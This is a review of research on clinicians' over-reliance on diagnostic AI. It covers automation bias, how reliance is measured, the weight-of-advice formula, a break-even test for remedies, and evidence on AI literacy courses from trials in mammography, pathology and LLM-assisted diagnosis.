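# Reducing clinicians' over-reliance on diagnostic AI: training, interface design and institutional rules

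## What over-reliance on diagnostic AI is, what causes it and how it is measured

Diagnostic AI is software that takes information about a patient, such as a scan, a tissue slide or a written history, and returns a suggested diagnosis, a risk score or a mark on the image. It is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. The clinician usually still makes the decision, so the AI's accuracy affects the patient mainly through what the clinician does with its output.

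Diagnostic AI can help clinicians substantially. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading. Any safeguard against the AI's mistakes has to preserve such gains.

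### The terms, with examples

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong and the clinician could have decided better without it. For example, a general practitioner looking at a picture of a child's eardrum would have called it normal, but the AI's output is "acute infection". She accepts it, and the child gets an antibiotic he does not need. If she would have made the same mistake alone, this would not be over-reliance, because the AI would not have changed her decision.

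Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring correct AI advice. For example, a physician under-relies if they have settled on pneumonia and dismiss a correct suggestion of a blood clot in the lung. This may have happened to some extent in a trial that Sánchez summarises. Fifty physicians worked through vignettes (written patient cases), some with access to GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that produces text. The physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Among other explanations, the researchers suggested that physicians had dismissed correct answers that clashed with their first impression, but they tested none of these explanations.

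Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It is a main cause of over-reliance but is distinct from it. A doctor who trusts a printed reading of "normal" on an electrocardiogram report over a trace that looks abnormal shows automation bias even if the report is right. It counts as over-reliance only when the doctor accepts a report that is wrong. Deskilling, the loss of ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation, is a separate harm.

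Wrong advice can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back for tests because the AI marked a harmless spot. An omission error is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the AI left unmarked.

The same tool can affect omission and commission errors differently. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to flag and 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged. On the unflagged cancers, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers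 they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But they correctly cleared more of the wrongly flagged healthy women with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). The tool displayed every region scoring 10 or more out of 100, and the researchers thought that readers may dismiss false prompts. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no prompt to dismiss. The exact figures will not carry over to a screening clinic, because the study had only ten readers and a test set full of AI errors, but they are a good reason to count omission and commission errors separately.

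The goal is calibrated reliance, in which clinicians trust the AI's advice to the degree that it is likely to be right in the case at hand.

### How strongly wrong advice affects clinicians

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and medical researchers took up the idea when decision support still meant electrocardiogram programs and drug alerts. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the standard early review in 2012. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that clinicians switched from a correct answer to a system's wrong one at rates of 6% to 11%. It also credits a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera with a pooled estimate that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. If that is a relative increase, it would raise an error rate of 20% to about 25%. These numbers are now mostly of historical interest,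 because five of the 2012 review's studies of such switches appeared between 1999 and 2006 and mainly concerned tasks other than reading images.

A breast imaging experiment produced a more dramatic result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale doctors use to classify breast findings and decide what to do next. Every mammogram came with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The figures for experience below come from an account of the experiment in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

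| Radiologists | Mean experience with mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed alike when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right. Dratsch said this surprised him in a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. When the suggested category was higher than the true one, the inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than either of the other groups did.

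The researchers supplied the suggestions in this experiment without using AI, but the radiologists believed that a newly developed product had produced them. This gave the researchers full control over which suggestions were wrong, but it also limits the result. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists to be susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening, which seems right. The artificial setting may have distorted the result in either direction, since frequent errors may have made some radiologists more cautious, while the ten correct suggestions at the start probably made radiologists less cautious.

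Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system and found a much smaller effect. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them practising pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The team had trained the AI, a cell detector, on one set of breast cancer images and also applied it to images from other sources. It was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially off on the rest, so its errors were the kind that real software makes on unfamiliar material.

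The team counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, about 7%, a participant who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when the AI was also wrong. In another 29, the AI turned a wrong answer into a right one. Overall, the estimates were still more accurate with AI. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

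The two experiments' results are consistent. When the AI disagreed with the pathologists, they mostly stayed on their own side of the 25% line, whether or not the AI was right. The 7% is also a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and so could not mislead them, whereas Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy only for cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

### Suggested causes

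One explanation for over-reliance is that checking an AI's answer takes effort and accepting it does not. The effort depends on the form of the output. A radiologist can inspect a marked region in a few seconds, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez hypothesizes that this difference helps explain why AI has helped clinicians more with images than with open-ended cases. Older theory tied automation bias to multitasking, but Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have since found it in people doing only one task. The difficulty of checking is therefore a plausible cause even without multitasking.

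Clinicians may also defer to a system because they believe it is better than they are. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment gave the supposed AI a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own BI-RADS skills a two, as Diagnostic Imaging reports. But clinicians may defer to human advice just as readily. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. If that holds generally, the problem is how clinicians handle advice from any source when they are uncertain, and AI is a new and plentiful source.

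The evidence is most clearly mixed for time pressure as a cause of over-reliance. In theory, a hurried clinician has less attention to spare and so relies on whatever answer is available. But of the earlier experiments outside medicine that Rosbach and colleagues cite, one found more reliance under time limits and another found less. Their own study put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without. Those wrong answers were further from the truth with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points on average compared with 19.4 without. Participants also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were timed. With only 19 such cases in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference in frequency. A countdown is also a poor imitation of time pressure at work, which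 comes from the specimens still waiting.

Experience seems to protect clinicians against over-reliance, though not always. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years of practice to over 15, and scored reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, a difference of about 0.18 between the highest band and the lowest, which had only two participants.

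In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between trainees and fully trained clinicians among 21 participants who judged written cases of possible autism. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the trainees got none of the cases right and the fully trained clinicians got two thirds right. Both figures are based on a handful of decisions, because only two cases had a wrong suggestion and each clinician saw at most one of them with the AI on.

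In a larger study, experienced doctors also became less accurate when the AI was wrong. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to classify 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or acute infection. The participants did this first alone and then immediately again with probability scores from an invented AI, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis on three of the photographs. On those three, accuracy fell from 35% to 17% among students and from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work.

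In the study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 points after bad advice, the largest fall of any group. They lost a smaller share of the answers they had got right alone, about a third, against half for the students. Hedman and colleagues write that the most experienced doctors were not misled, because a composite index of automation bias came out just below its neutral value for this group, but the accuracy figures do not support so strong a statement. The safest conclusion is that experienced clinicians give more right answers after bad advice than less experienced ones do, partly because they start with more.

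Confidence is harder to interpret. In the pathology study, participants who had been more sure of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, though this effect was at the edge of statistical significance, while those who felt more sure when using the AI relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI leads people to follow it. It is just as possible that following the AI makes people feel sure, because the computer agrees with them. Either way, people's confidence is a poor guide to whether the AI has misled them. On the three eardrum photographs with wrong AI scores, accuracy dropped from 41% to 25% across all participants, but their average confidence stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale.

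### How researchers measure reliance

The most direct way to measure over-reliance is to have clinicians answer alone, see the AI's output and answer again, then count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Researchers should also count switches from wrong to right after right advice, because counting only the harmful switches doesn't measure the AI's benefit.

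The result depends heavily on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues divided their 38 harmful switches by all 560 estimates made with AI. In the eardrum study, participants' first answers were right 322 times on photographs where the AI was wrong, and they gave up 174 of those answers. That is 54% of the occasions on which the AI could have misled them, but 3.2% of all 5,439 answers in the round with AI. The first figure measures how often people abandon a right answer after receiving wrong advice, while the second also depends on how often the AI was wrong. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which denominator each one used.

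People also change their minds without any advice. A pathologist who estimates 24% on one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later, which is enough to cross the 25% line. Neither the pathology study nor the eardrum study had a group that repeated the task unaided, so some of the switches in both may be ordinary inconsistency.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the clinician moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

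weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the clinician's initial estimate, A is the AI's advice and F is the clinician's final estimate. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI's figure is 20%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 points of a possible 20, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, a weight of 1 means she adopted it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and gives no value.

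Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's advice. This variant ignores direction. If the same pathologist moves away from the AI's advice and raises her estimate to 50%, the original formula gives −0.5, while the variant gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, as if she had followed the AI a little. The average in their study was 0.51. As a cross-check, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the participant's own first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's estimate, with a weight of 0.44.

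Rosbach and colleagues interpret these results as anchoring, or adjusting too little from the first answer one has seen. A weight near one half does not establish anchoring by itself, because meeting halfway is sensible when two judges are independent and about equally good. The paper itself cites 50% as the rational benchmark, though people usually give the advice of others a weight of about 30%. The better evidence of anchoring is that participants still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less, on images where it was worse than their own. The AI and the pathologist also look at the same tissue, so their estimates would tend to agree even if the pathologist never saw the AI's number. Some of the model's 0.44 may reflect that agreement.

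The third measure is clinicians' accuracy, calculated separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. It works for any kind of answer, does not require clinicians to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and shows both benefit and harm. It is the most useful of the three measures for testing a remedy, provided that the trial includes a comparison that the mammography experiment lacked.

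### Why a trial needs readings without AI

Suppose that clinicians score 80% when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong. The 60-point gap overstates the harm from wrong advice. Part of it is lost benefit, because correct advice raised the 80% and clinicians had no such help on the other cases. This part would appear even if they had ignored every wrong suggestion. Another part may exist because the cases the AI got wrong were harder. Only the remainder is harm, meaning that the clinicians would have done better without the AI.

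The eardrum study allows the sum to be done, because everyone also read the photographs alone.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 photographs where the AI was right | 67% | 83% | +16 points |
| 3 photographs where the AI was wrong | 41% | 25% | −16 points |
| Gap between the two rows | 26 points | 58 points | |

With AI, accuracy was 58 points lower on the three photographs where the AI was wrong than on the 18 where it was right. Only 16 of those points were harm from wrong advice. Another 26 were there without AI, because the three photographs were harder, and the other 16 came from the benefit of right advice on the 18. Readings with AI alone can't separate these effects. Overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75% with AI, because its advice was right on most of the photographs.

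According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no readings without AI, so nobody can split their 60-point gap in the same way. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 30% of those 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 10 points. If they would have rated 60% correctly, the drop was about 40 points. Without that comparison, it is also unclear whether the most experienced radiologists scored 45.5% because they resisted bad advice, were better at reading difficult mammograms, or both. It is therefore misleading to write, as many summaries of the experiment do, that accuracy "fell" from 80% to 20%, because those scores come from different mammograms and neither is a baseline.

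### A test for any remedy

Remedies for over-reliance usually make clinicians more doubtful or more careful. This should help when the AI is wrong, but it can also lead some clinicians to reject good advice. Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong.

Let q be the probability that the AI is right on a case. Let a be the clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right and b their accuracy when it is wrong, both without the remedy. Their overall accuracy is then

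qa + (1 − q)b

Now introduce the remedy. It adds g to accuracy when the AI is wrong and costs l when the AI is right, so overall accuracy becomes

q(a − l) + (1 − q)(b + g)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the net change:

**net change = (1 − q)g − ql**

The result does not depend on the starting accuracies a and b. Judging a remedy requires knowing its effect on each kind of case and the AI's accuracy where clinicians will use it.

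A remedy would look excellent in a trial if it raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI was wrong (g = 0.20) and lowered it by only 3 points when the AI was right (l = 0.03).

| Share of cases where the AI is right (q) | Gain from cases where it is wrong | Loss from cases where it is right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +10.0 points | −1.5 points | +8.5 points |
| 70% | +6.0 points | −2.1 points | +3.9 points |
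| 86% | +2.8 points | −2.6 points | +0.2 points |
| 95% | +1.0 points | −2.9 points | −1.9 points |

In the top row, half of the AI's answers are wrong, as they were for the physicians who received faulty advice in a trial of AI-trained doctors that Sánchez reviews. The middle rows match the AI's error rates for the last 40 mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues and for the eardrum photographs. The bottom row is closer to the error rate a hospital would hope for from a system it had bought. The remedy is the same in every row, but its effect goes from a clear success in the top row to a net loss in the bottom row.

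The gain equals the loss when q = g / (g + l), which here is 0.20 / 0.23, or about 87%. If the AI is right more often than that, the remedy lowers overall accuracy. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a remedy must gain 19 points on the cases the AI gets wrong for every point it loses on the cases the AI gets right, just to break even. Few trials are large enough to distinguish a one-point loss from no loss, so a report of "no significant harm" when the AI was right is weak evidence that the remedy did no harm.

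The formula simplifies by treating g and l as fixed while q varies. Clinicians who see a wrong answer in every second case will soon notice, and a warning may affect them differently than it affects colleagues who see one a week. The formula also leaves out the clinician's time. Because g and l come from comparing AI plus remedy with AI alone, the formula needs no readings without AI. A remedy can therefore pass this test and still leave clinicians worse off than they were before the AI was introduced. Detecting that requires a group that works without AI.

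Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but mistakes in medicine are rarely equally harmful. Rosbach and colleagues note that, in their task, if a pathologist overestimates the tumour cells in a sample that contains too few, the genetic test may give a false negative and lead to the wrong treatment. An underestimate generally does less harm. If the errors a remedy prevents are k times as harmful as the errors it causes, the balance becomes k(1 − q)g − ql. For the remedy in the table, with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the balance is positive when k exceeds 2.85. A remedy that prevents missed cancers but causes some unnecessary recalls could meet that condition, while one that does the opposite would be worse than its accuracy figure suggests.

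With the AI on, the Nottingham readers caught 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers it had failed to flag, but they made fewer needless recalls, correctly clearing 18 points more of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged. Averaged over those two groups of 14, their accuracy fell by about 7 points, a figure that hides both the larger loss in cancer detection and the gain among healthy women.

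## AI literacy courses for clinicians

AI literacy means knowing what an AI system can do, where it fails and how to check its output. Courses are an attractive remedy because they require no change to the software or the clinic's routine, and clinicians can apply what they learn to any tool. In trials, physicians who have taken such a course still follow wrong AI advice. Those trials had no untrained physicians for comparison, so how much the course helped is unknown.

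### What the courses teach

Courses on LLMs typically cover how the systems fail. An LLM answers by predicting likely text from patterns in its training data, so it can recommend an outdated treatment or cite a study that does not exist (a "hallucination") in the same assured tone as a correct answer. Learners also practise writing prompts, the requests given to the AI. A beginner who types "causes of chest pain" might later learn to add the patient's age, history and test results, and to ask for reasons. Learners are also taught to check the output against a source such as a clinical guideline.

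*Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* (2026) describes a typical short course, a three-hour workshop for fifth-year students at National Taiwan University. Its six modules, each about 25 minutes long, covered technology-assisted decisions, clinical reasoning and its biases, prompting, verification, patient-centred decisions and planning for later practice. In the verification module, students compared ChatGPT's answers with UpToDate and DynaMed, which summarise medical evidence for clinicians.

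Much of the teaching in these courses covers prompting, but a student can become much better at prompting and still be just as easy to mislead with wrong advice. A fuller prompt may make errors rarer, but it doesn't help the clinician spot the errors that remain. It could even make them harder to spot, because an LLM asked to justify a wrong diagnosis will usually give plausible reasons for it.

### How a course could prevent a wrong diagnosis

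*Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* presents the usual reasoning for AI literacy courses as a hypothesis. Students who know an LLM's limits should be more cautious, and should therefore consult guidelines, check the answer against the original evidence and look for counterexamples. Those who don't should be more likely to judge an answer by how smooth, complete and confident it sounds.

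An AI literacy course helps a patient only if it leads the clinician to suspect an error, check for it, and correct the diagnosis. Suppose a man has sudden chest pain from a tear in the wall of his aorta, and an LLM suggests a heart attack. His physician knows from her course that LLMs make mistakes, but she still has to notice that the difference in blood pressure between his arms fits a heart attack poorly, order a scan of the aorta, and change the diagnosis when the result comes back.

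A course can teach physicians that some AI answers are wrong but not which ones, so they may still not suspect a wrong answer when they see it. If an AI is wrong in one case out of 20, knowing this gives a physician no reason to doubt today's answer more than yesterday's. A physician who doubts every answer will under-rely on the 19 that are right. Fluent prose may make wrong answers even harder to spot by making them seem more reliable than they are, although Sánchez notes that none of the studies he identified tested this directly.

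*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that a physician who is suspicious of AI output may still not check it, especially when it is hard to verify. Long runs of correct answers are another obstacle to checking. In a brief on diagnostic safety, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively, partly because of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly.

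Clinicians who check an AI's advice can still be misled if they accept weak evidence as confirmation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an LLM, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right alone and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice had no citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. When they had been wrong alone and the LLM was right, citations raised the rate at which they accepted its advice from 34% to 77%. Citations explain only part of these differences if the cited answers were also more plausible in other ways. The results suggest that physicians may treat a citation as proof that an answer is sound, so a course should teach them to open the source and read it.

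Clinicians who correctly detect an AI error may still not know the right diagnosis. Hedman and colleagues gave participants wrong AI scores for three eardrum photographs. Participants had been right about these photographs only 41% of the time when working alone, so rejecting the AI's advice would have returned many of them to their own wrong answer.

A course can teach its material well and still leave most errors in place, because physicians can miss or fail to correct some errors at each step. As a hypothetical example, suppose that after a course physicians suspect 60% of the AI's wrong answers, properly check 70% of those, and reach the right diagnosis in 80% of the checks. They would then correct 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, of the wrong answers.

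*Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of AI-assisted decisions outside medicine, cites earlier experiments in which training people before they used an AI reduced inappropriate reliance on it. It adds that literacy training has succeeded only for people with certain characteristics. Whether clinicians have these characteristics is an open question.

### Trained physicians given wrong advice

The most direct evidence on trained clinicians comes from Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

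The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22 and gave everyone the same six vignettes and 75 minutes to diagnose them. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources, but did not have to. The researchers inserted errors into the treatment group's recommendations for three of the six vignettes, but inserted none into the control group's. A public registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

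Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The scoring plan appears in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Participants named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points for every part, so the main score measures their written reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

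| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−18.9 to −9.1) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they differ from the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. The interval for the reasoning score comes from NEJM AI, and the interval for the top diagnosis comes from the preprint. Both intervals are well away from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 44 physicians.

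These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the treatment group's recommendations were sound. If the treatment group did as well as the control group on the three vignettes with sound recommendations, it must have averaged about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the control group. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who did, the gap among them would be about 33 points. Both figures are rough, but they are better estimates of the effect of reading a wrong recommendation.

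The trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. It can't show how the course affected their performance, because every participant had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss; if they would have lost 14, it made no difference; and if they would have lost 7, it did harm, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the tool. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites the trial as evidence that literacy training "did not eliminate" automation bias. That wording is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that training doesn't work, which the trial did not test.

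The experimental setting also limits the result. As in the mammography experiment, errors were unrealistically frequent, which may have made physicians warier. The researchers also supplied the recommendations, so the physicians could not use their training in prompting to guard against errors. In a clinic, they could have questioned the LLM further, which might have exposed some errors or produced more arguments supporting them.

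### What trained physicians gain from an LLM

The same group had already tested whether trained physicians benefit from an LLM. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, they randomised 60 physicians in Pakistan to use conventional resources with or without ChatGPT-4o. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and 58 physicians completed it. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Akhtar's registration of the trial, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025), specifies at least 10 hours of training for every participant.

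Physicians with the LLM scored an average of 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

The training may explain the benefit, since an earlier American trial without such a course found almost none. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported that trial, the GPT-4 trial described earlier, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. A more recent study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, cites work suggesting that LLMs may help more when clinicians also receive literacy training.

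Part of the contrast arises because the American physicians started at 74% and had less to gain. It is fairer to compare how much of the available improvement each group achieved. In Pakistan, the LLM alone scored about 40 points more than physicians without it, and physicians with it gained 29 of those points, or about 70%. In the American trial, the LLM alone scored 16 points more than physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and physicians with access gained two of those points, or about an eighth.

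The physicians in Pakistan made much more use of the LLM, and training is one possible reason. But the trials also differed in country, physicians and model, and physicians who find the cases hard may accept more advice with or without training. Only a trial that randomises the training could separate these explanations.

A large gain would not prove that the course taught good judgement, because physicians can raise their scores by accepting whatever an LLM suggests when it is usually right. The 60-physician trial found a large benefit, and the trial with planted errors found a large loss. A course that only increased trust would produce both results, while one that improved judgement would also produce a large benefit but should reduce the loss. Without untrained groups for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the course improved judgement or only increased trust.

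### Whether the problem is specific to AI

In a critique of the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the physicians' errors automation bias. They argue that any wrong information would have a similar effect on a diagnosis. They also argue that the goal should be calibrated reliance, which can't be measured just by counting how often physicians follow the AI's errors.

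The trial does not answer the first argument because it had no group that received the same wrong advice from a human colleague. Without that comparison, it cannot show that physicians favoured the advice because it came from an AI. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, which supports the critics.

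The trial also had no group working without AI, so, as in the mammography experiment, an unknown part of the 14-point difference is lost benefit from correct advice. That part could be large. Physicians without an LLM scored only 42.6% in an earlier trial by the same research group, compared with a rough estimate of 62% for physicians who received flawed recommendations in this one. The two trials are not directly comparable, but the flawed recommendations may still have contained useful material and may have left some physicians better off than no advice.

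*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 pre-clinical students answered 25 exam questions, some without LLM help, some with reliable LLM explanations and others with authoritative but flawed ones. The flawed explanations made students significantly less accurate than those without help, while the reliable ones brought no improvement. Confidence rose with LLM assistance, and students who received misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. The trial tested students in an exam setting, without the course that the physicians in Pakistan had taken, but it included an unaided group, which the physician trial lacked.

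The objection therefore undermines the term "automation bias" more than the concern about patient safety, because a patient suffers the same harm whether the physician trusted a computer or would have trusted anyone. The cause matters more for course design. If physicians are vulnerable to wrong information from any source, lessons about hallucinations may do less good than general training in testing a diagnosis against the evidence.

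The critics' second argument leads to a framework of four zones of interaction between clinicians and AI, including one where the AI is dominant. The zones are treated differently because types of case differ in whether clinicians usually get them right alone and whether the AI does.

| | AI usually right | AI usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians usually right alone** | They will mostly agree, so extra checking costs time and changes few decisions. | Clinicians should keep their own answer, and more suspicion helps. |
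| **Clinicians usually wrong alone** | Clinicians gain by accepting the advice, and more suspicion causes under-reliance. | Neither answer is reliable. Suspicion helps only if it leads to another test or a specialist. |

The vignettes in the 60-physician trial mostly belong in the lower left cell, because the LLM alone outperformed the physicians who used it. Human review can lower performance when the AI alone is better than humans, according to research reported in Medical Economics, a trade magazine. Qazi and colleagues moved three vignettes into the right-hand column for the treatment group by planting errors, and the physicians had to work out which three.

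In a clinic, physicians have difficulty judging when a diagnostic AI is wrong because they don't have the correct diagnosis to check it against. A course can help by teaching how the particular tool fails, such as the types of scan or patient on which it performs badly. A warning that "AI makes mistakes" applies equally to every case, so it doesn't help clinicians decide when to be more suspicious.

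### What course evaluations have measured

Evaluations of teaching for medical students look more encouraging than the physician trial, but mostly because they measured something else.

| | Learners | Teaching | Main outcome | Untrained comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayden and colleagues | 185 second-year students | Lecture, then a case with a chatbot | Scored diagnoses | No |
| Taiwan workshop | 139 fifth-year students | Three-hour workshop | Self-rated AI literacy | No |
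| Yang and colleagues | 372 students on clinical rotations | Supervised use of AI over 12 months | Self-rated literacy and critical thinking | No |

Of these, only the exercise in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) assessed students' diagnoses. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to improve and because unusually low scores tend to rise on a second attempt anyway.

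Students whose answers improved and students whose answers worsened both rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings alone are weak evidence for this, because a student can correctly report that the AI influenced her without judging whether it helped. The 26 worse answers are stronger evidence, because those students ended up with a poorer ranking soon after a lecture on AI's limitations. But every student attended the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether more answers would have worsened without it.

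The Taiwan workshop produced large gains in self-rated AI literacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose from 3.57 before the workshop to 4.23 immediately after it, and students' ratings of their ability to evaluate AI rose from 3.45 to 4.23. In later interviews and written reflections, students described verification as necessary, and one said, "The first step is always to verify or read through myself."

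These answers show that the students understood what the instructors wanted them to do, but not whether they would do it with a patient waiting. The instructors also assessed the outcomes, which may have encouraged favourable answers, and there was no comparison group. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* acknowledges that it is unclear whether the gains improve diagnosis. The gains could even be a risk if students become more confident in their ability to catch errors without catching more of them.

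In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied experience with AI rather than a course. They surveyed students in China at the start of supervised clinical rotations and again after six and 12 months. Students who reported more use of AI diagnosis tools at the start tended to report higher AI literacy at six months, and those with higher literacy at that point tended to report better critical thinking at 12 months. These results are compatible with literacy improving judgement, but also with conscientious students using the tools more, learning more and rating their own thinking more highly.

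The study's estimate of how much literacy contributes is unreliable. Yang and colleagues report a total association of 0.237 between early AI use and later critical thinking, of which 0.142 passes through literacy. That is 60% of the total, but they give the share as 38%, a figure that Ong and colleagues repeat in their editorial. Multiplying the two steps of the path, 0.341 and 0.289, gives 0.099, or about 42%. All three percentages are based on questionnaire answers, not on how often students accepted a wrong diagnosis.

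### The trial that could measure the effect of training

A search found no trial that randomised clinicians to AI literacy training or no training and then measured how often they accepted wrong advice. The search covered preprints but not the main database of medical journals, so such a trial may exist. The group in Pakistan has since tested a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, but all 72 physicians had AI training, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

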